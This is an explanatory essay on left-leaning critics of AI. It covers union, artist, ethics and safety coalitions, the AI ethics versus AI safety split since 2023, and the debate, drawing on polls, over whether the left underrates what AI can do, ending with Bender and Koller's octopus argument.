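# Left-Leaning Critics of AI: Their Reasons, Their Conclusions and Coalitions on AI Governance

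## The groups that criticize AI and their different reasons

Left-leaning critics of artificial intelligence (AI) are the socialists, progressives, labor and civil-rights advocates, and academics and writers close to them, who oppose how companies build AI or how employers and governments use it. They disagree about what AI can do. Some regard it as mostly hype, meaning claims that exceed the evidence, especially claims that serve those who sell AI or invest in it. Others oppose AI because they think it works well enough to be dangerous. Many of the restraints these critics ask for also have supporters outside the left, among religious conservatives and people who fear that humanity will lose control of AI.

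### What a language model does

Most of the dispute concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) defines a language model as a system trained on string prediction, which means estimating how likely each token is given some context. In a chatbot, a token is usually a word or part of one.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is". The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, perhaps 0.95 for "Paris", with the rest spread over thousands of others. The program picks one token, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. This process, called next-token prediction, produces essays and computer programs one token at a time.

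The probabilities come from training. A program runs the model on a very large body of text and repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, so that the tokens that really came next receive higher probabilities. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and learned from 570 gigabytes of text. Companies then train their models further, for example on people's ratings of answers and on problems whose solutions a computer can check. "Next-token prediction" therefore describes the form of the output, but not how a model arrives at its probabilities or whether any of that process counts as understanding, which Bender and her co-authors deny.

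### Three kinds of claim

People who argue about AI often fail to distinguish between claims that need different evidence. A capability claim is about what AI systems can do. A social forecast is about what will happen to jobs, politics or the climate once people use them. A policy claim is about what governments, companies or unions should do.

A press conference in April 2026 combined a capability claim, a social forecast and a policy claim. According to Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026), Bernie Sanders, the democratic socialist senator from Vermont, said that unless people resist, millions of truck, bus and taxi drivers will very likely lose their jobs within a decade. This forecast assumes that software can drive about as well as a person. Sanders was also bringing labor leaders together to press Congress for a moratorium on AI data centers while policymakers assess their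 impact. Any one of the three claims could be wrong even if the other two are right. For example, the software might work, but drivers could keep their jobs if lawmakers require a human at the wheel. Sean O'Brien, president of the Teamsters union, has called for such a rule for robotaxis, so the same fear can lead to a different policy.

In *The AI Backlash is to be Expected*, a sympathetic account of the left's hostility to AI, Diehl warns critics against a related mistake, confusing "is" with "ought". An office worker may use AI to produce reports that nobody needs. Critics can object to the reports, or to the economy that pays for them, but this is still a use of AI, and in Diehl's view critics who deny it damage the credibility of all their other arguments.

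An argument is sound when its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. Suppose someone argues that chatbots cannot write a usable script, that studios should not give work to tools that cannot do it, and that studios should therefore not give scriptwriting to chatbots. The conclusion follows, but if a chatbot does write a usable script, the first premise is false and the argument is unsound. The conclusion may still be right, because a different argument may support it, for instance that the company trained its chatbot on writers' scripts without paying them. Similarly, even if studios should keep their writers, that does not show that chatbots write badly.

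### The groups and their common opponent

The table gives each group's chief reason and usual demand. The last row is the side that all the others oppose.

| Group | Chief reason | Usual demand |
|---|---|---|
| Unions | Employers will use AI to replace or monitor workers, and owners will keep the gains | Bargaining rights over AI, a say for workers in its design, transparency |
| Artists | Companies train AI on creative work without permission or pay, then compete with its makers | Licenses, payment, a right to refuse |
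| AI ethics researchers | Automated systems already discriminate, exploit and surveil, and nobody answers for it | Documentation, accountability, bans on some uses |
| Environmental and local groups | Data centers consume power, water and land at the expense of their neighbors and the climate | Moratoria on data centers, disclosure of resource use |
| Socialists | A few private owners control the technology and take the wealth it creates | Public or cooperative ownership, a wide sharing of gains |
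| Populist and religious right | An unaccountable tech elite threatens family, faith and human dignity | Protection of children, no legal personhood for AI |
| AI safety advocates | Advanced AI could escape human control and cause a catastrophe, even extinction | A pause or ban on the most powerful systems, independent oversight |
| *Opponent:* accelerationists in the industry | Faster progress brings prosperity and keeps the country ahead of its rivals | Few rules, a federal override of state AI laws, quick permits for data centers |

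Unions and artists mostly make demands about the terms on which AI is used. The AFL-CIO, which represents nearly 15 million Americans according to Axios' *15 million workers vs. Big Tech's AI rush* (2025), launched its AI agenda in October 2025. The Stand (2025) lists collective bargaining over AI, copyright protection and worker-centered training among its principles. The federation does not ask anyone to stop building AI, and its *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a path on which technology makes work better and safer, "with good union jobs". Shawn Fain, president of the United Auto Workers, wants workers to receive a fair share of the profits and has pressed for a 32-hour week.

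Creators make a property claim as well as a labor claim. The Authors Guild joined a campaign called "Stealing Isn't Innovation", which demands that companies not train AI on unlicensed work. Local 802 AFM's *Stealing Isn't Innovation*, from the New York musicians' union, adds that creators must be able to opt out of training altogether. More than 31,000 creators and organizations had signed a similar statement when the British Copyright Council published *BCC signs global AI statement*. A company could fully meet this complaint by buying licenses from willing artists, whatever its models could do.

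Human-rights advocates go further and argue that AI is unwelcome in some areas of life. Just Security's 2024 essay *Beyond AI Safety Narratives* makes this case and recalls their campaigns against facial recognition and against automated decisions in criminal justice and welfare. It also endorses a proposal by Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, and two others for worker cooperatives and community control of data. Many socialists would support the same proposal, which shows how far the groups overlap. *AI Risks*, a 2023 essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on Schneier on Security, proposes a publicly run AI project to compete with AI companies. It also cites the science-fiction author Ted Chiang's view that fears of runaway AI are really fears of uncontrolled capitalism.

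The environmental complaint about AI is based on its use of physical resources, including water. The Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future* reports that a medium-sized data center uses an estimated 360,000 gallons of water a day for cooling. It adds that nobody can be sure of the true total because companies do not publish the data.

Critics on the right often object to the very purpose of AI development. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) quotes Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies, who accuses Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families". Transhumanism is the wish to use technology to take humanity beyond its biological limits.

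Some of these reasons are in tension. A union that fears mass replacement assumes AI can do the work well, or at least well enough to satisfy an employer, while a critic of hype thinks companies exaggerate what it can do. Some critics hold both views. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI's effects on society, said in 2023 that AI might put large numbers of creative workers out of work and that companies were overhyping their products, as AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause* records. The two views are compatible if employers will accept a poor substitute because it is cheap, but they are harder to reconcile the more job losses a critic predicts.

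Schneier and Sanders illustrate the accelerationists' position with the investor Reid Hoffman, who says the answer is "not to slow down technology but to accelerate it". Bloomberg Government's *AI Schism Grips Washington as Tech, Labor Vie for Upper Hand* (2026) reports that technology executives and Trump administration officials met in Washington in March 2026 at an event that OpenAI and Google helped fund, and that labor leaders met two days later at a rival event sponsored by the AFL-CIO. President Trump's AI framework of the same month asks Congress to overturn state AI rules (preemption) and to speed up permits for data centers. Union leaders objected to both, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* (2026), though the framework's protection for workers' names and likenesses could help unions in bargaining.

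People in "the industry" hold different views, however. Some of those who build the most powerful systems also warn that AI might kill everyone, and that fact contributed greatly to the hostility between two of the groups in the table.

### How AI ethics and AI safety came apart

AI safety is the field and movement concerned with severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control over it. AI ethics is concerned mainly with present harms such as discrimination, surveillance and exploitation. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces AI safety to Nick Bostrom's and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar, gave the field much of its direction. AI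 ethics grew out of critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science. Both fields want AI to respect human values, but safety researchers tend to ask how to make a system pursue its designers' goals, while ethics researchers ask whose goals those are.

The *Stochastic Parrots* paper of March 2021 became the best-known statement of the ethics side. In it, Bender and colleagues argue that language models can be too big, for several reasons. Training uses a great deal of energy. One estimate they cite puts a single training run of BERT, a small model by later standards, on a par with a flight across the United States. The people who benefit from the models are seldom those who suffer most from climate change. Text from the internet overrepresents dominant views, including racist and misogynist ones, and developers gather more of it than anyone can document. Readers also take fluent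 text for meaningful text, although Bender and colleagues describe a language model as only "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms". They called such a system a stochastic parrot, "stochastic" meaning governed by probability. Their main recommendations were to consider environmental impact and financial cost first and to collect only as much data as a team can document. These recommendations rest largely on the problems with size, and much less on the parrot image the paper is remembered for.

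Google fired Gebru, who was co-leading its AI ethics team, after she refused to take her name off the paper, according to Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots*. Many in AI ethics saw this as proof that the companies would not tolerate criticism of their main product.

In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. The letter warned of propaganda, lost jobs and "nonhuman minds" that might replace humanity. More than 31,000 people eventually signed it, including Elon Musk. It cited *Stochastic Parrots* as the first source for its opening statement that AI with "human-competitive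 intelligence" poses profound risks.

The letter angered Gebru and her three co-authors on the paper. "They basically say the opposite of what we say and cite our paper," Gebru wrote in a post quoted by the Mail & Guardian. Emily Bender called the letter a "hot mess". Margaret Mitchell complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring active harms was a privilege some people did not have. In a joint statement at the end of March, the four tied the letter to longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh very heavily in present decisions. Axbom (2023) reproduces that passage, along with their dismay at how many computing professionals had signed.

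DAIR Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by the research institute that Gebru founded after Google, agrees with a number of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media. It points out that Gebru and her co-authors had proposed them in 2021, and complains that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, a phrase quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. The statement attributes the harms to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems" and asks regulators for transparency, accountability and an end to exploitative labor practices. The two sides therefore shared several policy claims but disagreed about AI's capabilities and, as a result, about which dangers came first.

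The dispute intensified in May 2023, when more than 350 researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of the field, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind (Goudarzi, 2023). Critics on the left thought the company heads were advertising their product by calling it terrifying. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* had already accused Musk of this over the pause letter, while allowing that he might believe what he was saying.

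By then the critics' standard objection was that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. One version concerns scarce resources. Roytburg and Miller describe the worry that money, talent and attention spent on unlikely catastrophes are lost to people whom AI is harming now, so justice for them is always deferred. The other version concerns power. Nature's June 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages nations to race for it, which brings firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them. The editorial added that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation.

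Replies came quickly. In *Nature and the Machines*, Price and Connelly (2023) objected to critics who want to push existential risk aside or into the distant future. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, two young safety researchers, Brauner and Chan, argued that work on AI's current problems could also help prevent extinction. If that is right, the resources version of the charge is much weaker, since the same money serves both ends. The power version would still hold, because a company can profit from frightening people even when the fear is justified. Researchers have since run experiments to test whether warnings of extinction draw public concern away from present harms.

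### Relations since 2023

Researchers in the two fields still work mostly separately. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations were within one field. This figure probably overstates the separation, because when they sorted the papers into fields by keyword, about half of the researchers with two or more papers had worked in both fields.

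Open hostility between AI ethics and AI safety is rare in research papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, had a language model classify 3,555 papers by how they treat the other field, and checked 272 of the results themselves. They put 95.4% of the papers under "disengagement". Only 32 attacked the other field's whole approach, and 59 tried to join the two fields' problems while addressing their differences. Attacks were about four times as common in AI ethics (1.48% of papers) as in AI safety (0.34%). Disengagement is usually less deliberate than it sounds, since a paper on a technical fault in a model has no particular reason to discuss the other field. The study leaves out newspapers and social media, where most of the 2023 fight took place.

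The change has been larger outside the universities. The endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), one of several joint statements since 2025, include the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, Progressive Democrats of America, the Future of Life Institute, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded the AI Now Institute. In May 2026, 40 organizations led by labor groups and their allies sent a letter asking Congress to put workers at the center of federal AI legislation, and the Future of Life Institute added its name after the letter had gone out, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026).

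## The charge that left-leaning critics misjudge what AI can do

Some writers who are themselves worried about AI think that many left-leaning critics underrate what AI systems can do, and that these critics argue and plan badly as a result. Because the charge is about capabilities, a critic could accept it in full and still object to everything AI companies are doing.

### "Fake and sucks" or "real and dangerous"

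An early version of the charge was aimed at AI skeptics in general rather than at the left. In December 2024, after attending a conference in Berkeley, the technology journalist Casey Newton divided AI's critics into two camps in Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*. Outsiders who write about AI in newsletters and on social networks tend to think that it "is fake and sucks", while people who build or study it tend to think that it is "real and dangerous". Newton agreed with the second camp.

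Newton used "real" to mean a genuine innovation that would probably sustain a large and profitable industry. ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users by then, and technology companies planned to spend about $250 billion on AI infrastructure in the following year. Newton also kept a file of surprising uses, such as detecting tuberculosis from the sound of a patient's voice. According to Newton, the other camp reasons that language models only predict text, so they cannot become superintelligent, meaning far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. In his account, the camp also holds that larger models have begun to bring smaller gains and that these limits are permanent, so the industry will probably never earn back what it has spent.

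Newton's best point was about the evidence that skeptics choose. He wrote that they stare at the floor of AI's abilities while engineers keep raising the ceiling. His example was Gary Marcus, a retired professor of psychology and neural science, who had published questions that GPT-2 and GPT-3 answered absurdly but GPT-4 answered correctly. Marcus told Newton that newer models often learn from the exact examples that critics publish, and that correcting one error is different from building a system that no longer makes errors of that kind. This is a fair reply about old examples, but it makes the skeptic hard to refute unless he says in advance which new examples would change his mind.

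Marcus replied to the essay the next day in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*. He complained of a false dichotomy, because a system that gets facts wrong can still produce propaganda or help choose targets for weapons. He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, to arrive eventually by other methods. He thought even a 5% chance that he was wrong about slowing progress was reason enough to prepare immediately. His second reply, *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, added that few skeptics denied the rapid gains of 2020 to 2022 and that the dispute was over whether the pace would last. Marcus was the only member of the camp Newton had named, and Newton had himself conceded that Marcus "doesn't say that AI is fake and sucks, exactly".

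Benjamin Riley, a writer on education who calls himself an AI skeptic, thought that two camps were far too few. In Cognitive Resonance's *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* he described nine kinds of skeptic:

- cognitive scientists who doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI
- linguists and neuroscientists who study the models' limits
- critics of AI art and literature
- critics of AI in schools
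- scholars of technology and oppression around DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute
- "neo-Luddite" commentators, such as the journalists Ed Zitron and Brian Merchant
- skeptics of AI doom, such as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor at Princeton
- programmers and researchers who explain how the models work and where they fail
- Marcus, who fits several groups and gets a category to himself

Riley asked whether each group's members think AI is fake or sucks. He answered "no" for seven groups and "kind of" for the neo-Luddites, and gave no answer for Marcus. Teachers, for instance, would not worry about students using chatbots to avoid thinking if they thought chatbots were fake. Riley relied on his own impressions and polled nobody, although the programmer Simon Willison wrote that Riley's placement of him sounded right (Willison (2024), in *11th December 2024*).

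Riley's verdict on the DAIR group matters most here because the group includes Emily Bender, whom later proponents of the charge blame for the left's mistake. Riley says its members see AI's power as significant and dangerous. Someone can believe that and still think a language model understands nothing. The word "fake" is ambiguous between these two issues, since it can mean either that a system does not work or that it does not think.

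Not all left-wing replies to Newton refuted the charge. Paris Marx, in Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has "real and dangerous" consequences*, agreed that AI can both suck and be dangerous, but called AGI "little more than a sci-fi dream" of executives and engineers.

### From a simple mechanism to a small effect

In February 2026 Dan Kagan-Kans made this charge explicitly against the left in Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*. He believes left-wing writers assume that how language models work settles what AI can do, and he quotes four magazines. According to The Nation, AI "only 'knows' anything in the same way that a calculator knows" a sum. According to The New Republic, chatbots "simply 'predict' the next word in a sequence" and cannot think or understand language. A writer in The New York Review of Books compares them to plagiarists who "regurgitate and rearrange fragments"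 of existing text. N+1 credits language models with "unrivaled pattern-processing power" but no judgment or intelligence. Kagan-Kans traces this view to Bender and her co-authors' image of the stochastic parrot.

Kagan-Kans accepts that one step of next-token prediction is fairly simple. But training repeats that step trillions of times, and he thinks a system that must predict every kind of text probably has to build representations of the world the text describes. Whether such a system understands anything is a separate dispute, since his argument requires only that a simple cause can have a large effect. Carbon dioxide makes up 0.04% of the atmosphere, which sounds too little to warm the planet, but its molecules absorb infrared radiation in ways that nitrogen and oxygen cannot. He regards "AI just predicts the next token" as the same kind of remark, because it describes a mechanism and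 people mistake that description for proof that nothing important is happening.

The political scientist Yascha Mounk reasons the same way in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*. He argues that if a chatbot instantly does work that took skilled people weeks, it will change the world however it does it. He also doubts that pattern matching is a defect. IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by calculating enormous numbers of possible sequences of moves. A language model plays chess by predicting which move fits the patterns in the games it was trained on, and Mounk thinks this is closer to how Kasparov himself played.

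Gita Jackson rejected the whole argument in Aftermath's *The Left Doesn't Hate Technology, We Hate Being Exploited*. Jackson wrote that next-token prediction "is still exactly as simple as it sounds", because arithmetic done billions of times is still arithmetic, and the result is a pattern-matching machine that cannot reason. Jackson also pointed out, correctly, that Kagan-Kans gives no evidence for his claim about representations of the world. But the argument from simplicity doesn't answer his point, since every computer program consists of simple operations on numbers, including the programs that land aircraft. To show that AI's effects are small, a critic has to look at what the systems do. Jackson does this only once, noting that they often miscount the letter r in "strawberry", which is a very small sample of their work. Jackson's essay is therefore both an objection to the charge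 and an example of what Kagan-Kans was describing.

Kagan-Kans's four quotations are weaker evidence than he suggests. In them, critics deny that AI has knowledge, understanding, originality or judgment, but they do not name a useful task that it cannot do. A writer could believe all four and still expect AI to put most translators out of work. Kagan-Kans assumes that readers take "it does not understand" to mean "it cannot do much". Many probably do, but he gives no evidence that they do.

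Another line from N+1 supports him better. In autumn 2025 its writers predicted that AI's pace of improvement, "already slowing with the release of GPT-5, will stall". This forecast about capability failed within weeks, when Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released Gemini 3, GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.5.

Kagan-Kans extends the comparison with climate denial beyond this inference. Conservatives used to argue that warming was not happening or, if it was, that it did not matter, and he hears the same two claims about AI. The comparison is unfair in one way, because climate deniers rejected findings on which independent scientists had broadly agreed, while AI researchers disagree about how far present methods will go. Climate deniers' doubts also suited the oil industry, whereas the AI researchers who are confident often work for companies that benefit from that confidence. Jackson's distrust of AI comes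 largely from watching technology companies say whatever helps their revenue.

In another way, AI's critics have less excuse than climate deniers, because almost anyone can try a chatbot while few people can check the planet's temperature. Mounk's example is a New Yorker essay in which Jia Tolentino calls AI "frankly gross" and mentions that she has never used ChatGPT.

### Whether the investment needs a con to explain it

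Kagan-Kans thinks that left-wing critics who see AI as only a kind of autocomplete attribute the trillions of dollars invested in it to trickery. Bender and Alex Hanna call artificial intelligence "a con" in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. The science-fiction and technology writer Cory Doctorow describes executives who must keep the market expecting growth until the next bubble arrives. Kagan-Kans answers that the AI laboratories' revenues have been growing fivefold to tenfold a year, and that the public adopted ChatGPT faster than any earlier consumer technology. Tricking investors would not explain this demand from customers.

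Customers' use of AI is better evidence that it works than investors' spending, because people who use a product every week know more about whether it helps them. Newton treated the planned spending as a sign that technology companies had "already seen something real", but he admitted that venture capitalists sometimes misjudge a whole sector, as they did with cryptocurrency. A product can also be both useful and oversold, so evidence that AI works does not refute the claim that companies exaggerate. Kagan-Kans thinks a crash is entirely possible, though he doubts it would stop AI development.

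He also finds a contradiction in what critics say about jobs. They say employers are replacing workers with software that cannot do the work, a picture he calls "practically Cubist". The New York Times columnist Ross Douthat makes a similar complaint in *The left need sharper AI politics* (2026), describing progressives who dismiss AI as useless but also warn that fascists and plutocrats will use it to oppress everyone.

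David Karpf, a professor at George Washington University, had already given the best answer to this charge. His *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate* distinguishes two kinds of harm. One comes from a technology that works as intended, but on a larger scale than anyone planned for. The other comes when institutions grow to depend on a technology whose flaws remain, so a technology can be both useless and oppressive. Karpf's example of the second kind is ShotSpotter, a sensor system that is supposed to locate gunfire. Police departments spent millions on it, but its error rate never fell far enough, and according to Karpf, officers wasted their time and harassed many Black people.

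Karpf's answer covers only the jobs that AI does badly, and a critic who relies on it has to keep checking which jobs those are. He concedes that Newton is right to be frustrated with skeptics who never admit how much AI has improved. He adds that AI's promoters have been wrong too. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton advised hospitals to stop training radiologists because he expected AI to replace them within five years.

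### Whom the left listens to

Kagan-Kans attributes the left's skepticism to where it gets its information. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a program on AI's future at the University of Cambridge, told him that the researchers most optimistic about rapid progress have disproportionately gone to work in industry, partly because the research needs so much computing power. Those who stayed in universities are therefore more doubtful on average. Peer review then delays their papers until the models they tested are a generation or two old, as the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz has described. Kagan-Kans concludes that industry has probably become too optimistic and academia too skeptical. People who trust professors but not companies hear only the doubters, and he thinks nearly all of them are on the left.

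This is plausible, but he supports it with two interviews and no count of who moved where. Riley's list includes two counterexamples, François Chollet, who had only recently left Google DeepMind, and Murray Shanahan, who worked both there and at Imperial College London. Riley puts both among the scientists who doubt that larger language models will be enough for AGI. A historian who commented under Kagan-Kans's essay reported that humanities scholars worry mainly about what chatbots do to education. Professors who think ChatGPT has killed the college essay consider it capable.

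Kagan-Kans is more convincing about Bender's own argument that a system trained only on the form of language "cannot in principle" learn meaning. If she is right, no improvement in what the system can do would count against her claim, so it belongs to the philosophy of language. Kagan-Kans accepts that she knows this. He objects to people who repeat the claim third-hand and believe they are reporting a measurement of AI's abilities.

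### What the left would lose

Kagan-Kans thinks that ignoring AI would hurt the left itself first. He quotes Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who argues that whoever reaches a big problem first sets the rules for debating it. Ignoring AI may also hurt the left in elections, since 44% of Republican political consultants use AI for work every day, compared with 28% of Democratic ones. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thinks the left is missing a chance to make public services work better. Everyone else would be left unprepared, because people who are sure that the bubble will burst have little reason to design rules for a technology that survives it.

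The figures for consultants show only who uses AI, and a Democrat might refuse to use it on principle while thinking it works very well. Writers on the left also disagreed about the forecast. Brian Merchant titled his reply *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*, while Bracy, in *The Critics are Right*, agreed that progressives risk losing the political argument.

Douthat is more interested in the questions the left has put off. If AI increases wealth and disrupts employment, the left could defend human jobs, even inefficient ones, or tax the new wealth and pay everyone a dividend. Some billionaires already seem eager to offer the dividend. Sam Altman has funded a basic income experiment, and Elon Musk has promised a "universal high income". Douthat thinks the left should decide now what terms it would accept and consider how such a bargain would affect the power of the rich in the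 long run.

He also asks whether the left will defend the special status of human beings, which some of its thinkers have spent years questioning. He is partly grateful to the progressives who frustrate him, because they often dismiss AI in the name of human uniqueness. If he is right about their motive, some of their apparent claims about what AI can do are really moral claims about the value of human art and thought, and better models would not refute them.

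### The exceptions

Kagan-Kans excludes a good part of the left from his charge, although his title is about "the left". He praises Bernie Sanders for warning about AI and credits the Biden administration with taking it seriously in its last years. Alex Bores, a New York state assemblymember who was running for Congress on a promise to regulate AI, told Kagan-Kans that constituents come to him worried about what AI can do. Matt Bruenig, founder of the left-wing People's Policy Project, does not share the autocomplete view, but he explains sympathetically why others distrust an industry that spent the previous decade promoting cryptocurrencies, which he considers useless for production. Another exception is the British journalist Aaron Bastani, whose book *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* imagines machines that free everyone from toil, although Jackson notes that Bastani does not seem to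 like generative AI.

Kagan-Kans concludes that left-of-center politicians have a better grasp of AI than the intellectuals do. His charge therefore applies mainly to some magazines, some academics and the people who repeat them on social media. It does not fit the unions, whose demands assume that AI can change or replace their members' work.

Those who make this charge also disagree about which publications dismiss AI. Kagan-Kans praises The New Yorker and The New York Times for considering a wide range of views on AI. Mounk takes his most extreme example from The New Yorker, and says that a depressingly large share of mainstream coverage is a form of "AI denialism". He counts three forms: calling AI incompetent, calling it a stochastic parrot, and predicting that it will have little effect on the economy.

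The prediction about the economy is a social forecast, so it does not belong with the other two. An economist can accept everything Mounk says about AI's abilities and still expect slow change. Mounk himself believes that AI already matches the most skilled doctors at many important tasks, but that strict regulation and the medical profession's influence have kept it from changing how medicine works.

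Other writers have noticed how few people the accusers name. In *The AI backlash backlash*, Read finds the targets of such columns vague and notes that the statistician Nate Silver seemed to be answering two tweets. Douthat introduces his account of the left with "if I may generalise" and quotes no one who dismisses AI. Kagan-Kans quotes more people than the others do, but he chose the quotations himself and does not report how many articles in the same magazines took a different view.

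### How common dismissal is

None of these writers cites a survey of what people on the left believe about AI's abilities. The closest evidence is from polls of American adults that report answers by party. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,122 citizens how AI compared with professionals at ten tasks. The table shows the percentage who said AI was somewhat or much worse.

| Task | Democrats | Republicans | Harris voters | Trump voters |
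|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 25 | 16 | 32 | 19 |
| Creating software | 29 | 21 | 35 | 24 |
| Conducting scientific research | 41 | 35 | 47 | 36 |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 45 | 41 | 50 | 40 |
| Creating visual art | 47 | 36 | 53 | 39 |
| Writing news articles | 49 | 36 | 55 | 39 |
| Providing customer service | 51 | 47 | 60 | 51 |
| Writing TV scripts | 53 | 38 | 61 | 42 |
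| Driving cars | 54 | 53 | 60 | 56 |
| Conducting therapy | 58 | 57 | 66 | 56 |

Democrats rated AI lower than Republicans did on every task, but often only slightly. With 300 to 400 people in each party, a gap of less than about ten points on a single task could easily be chance. The gaps between 2024 voters for Kamala Harris and Donald Trump were wider. They were widest for scripts, news articles and visual art, which people may have rated low partly because they dislike machine-made work.

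People can give AI a low rating without dismissing it. Someone who thought in 2025 that AI was a worse therapist than a trained human may well have been right. "Much worse" comes closer to dismissal, and the share of Harris voters who chose it ranged from 18% for translation to 41% for therapy, compared with 9% to 27% of Trump voters. On software, 49% of Harris voters thought AI was already at least as good as professionals. Expectations for the future differed less by party on some tasks. For example, 34% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans expected AI to be better than professionals at diagnosis within ten years.

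The parties still differed a year later. YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?* (2026) reports a July poll in which respondents judged whether AI was better or worse at thinking than themselves and thirteen other people. Republicans rated AI higher than Democrats did in most comparisons. Yet more Democrats said "better" than "worse" for everyone except Barack Obama, Bill Gates and the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to rate AI above Trump, JD Vance and Musk, so party loyalty clearly affected the answers.

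Few Americans deny that AI matters. When YouGov (2026) asked in the spring how much AI would affect society, 61% of Americans said "a lot" and 5% said "a little" or "not at all". Democrats make up about a third of such samples, so even if that entire 5% were Democrats, they would make up roughly one in six Democrats.

Polls about AI's effects show that Democrats like it less than Republicans do, but disliking AI is different from misjudging what it can do. In a Harris poll reported by Axios (2026), 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had improved over the past year. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found in June and July that 66% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans expected AI to harm employment over the next ten years. In its February and March survey, 57% of each party expected AI to benefit medical research. Democrats therefore seem to expect large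 effects from AI, many of them bad.

The autocomplete view is not widespread among the public either. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, analyzed an August 2025 survey of 2,301 American adults. Only 28% described how a chatbot answers as "guessing what words should come next", while 45% thought it looks the answer up in a database. Mishra does not break these answers down by party.

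None of these polls separates socialists or progressives from other Democrats, or covers the writers and academics Kagan-Kans has in mind. There appears to be no survey of that group. A researcher could test his charge by taking a year of articles about AI from the four magazines and recording what each one claims AI can and cannot do.

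## The skeptics' case that AI is oversold

People who think AI is oversold usually make two arguments. The first is that a language model handles words without understanding them, so it cannot do much of what its makers promise. The second is that companies gain money and power when the public believes those promises, while other people bear the harm. Most skeptics make both arguments, but the two need different evidence.

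### The octopus and the bear

When researchers and journalists began to write that models such as BERT and GPT-2 understood language, two linguists objected. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning, even in principle. (NLU stands for natural-language understanding.)

They use "form" to mean anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) that each join an expression e to a communicative intent i, something a speaker can use e to get across. Understanding means working out i from e. If a guest says "It's freezing in here", the intent may be to get someone to close the window. Intents concern things outside language, whether physical, like the window, or abstract, like a bank account.

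The argument has three premises:

1. Meaning links expressions to something outside language.
2. A language model learns only from text, which is form.
3. Form alone does not contain enough information to recover the link.

If all three are true, a language model cannot learn meaning, however much text it reads.

A thought experiment illustrates this. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will answer A. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

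The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did to similar messages. A is satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Then a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs for help making a weapon, and the octopus has no idea what she is talking about.

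Bender and Koller also imagine a model trained on all the Java code on the code-sharing site GitHub, but not on what the programs do when they run. Asking that model for a program's output would be ridiculous, they say, because its training included nothing about what programs output. Children don't learn language from form alone either. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not pick up German from it.

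### What counts as meaning

The conclusion depends heavily on how meaning is defined. Gyges, in *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, calls the argument circular because its definition places meaning outside language, while text is inside language. Christopher Manning, a computational linguist at Stanford, prefers a broader definition. Weil (2023), in *You Are Not a Parrot*, quotes him as proposing that a word's meaning is "simply a description of the contexts in which it appears". On that view, text provides what a learner needs. Weil also reports that Manning is a partner in a fund that invests in AI, while Bender has no financial stake.

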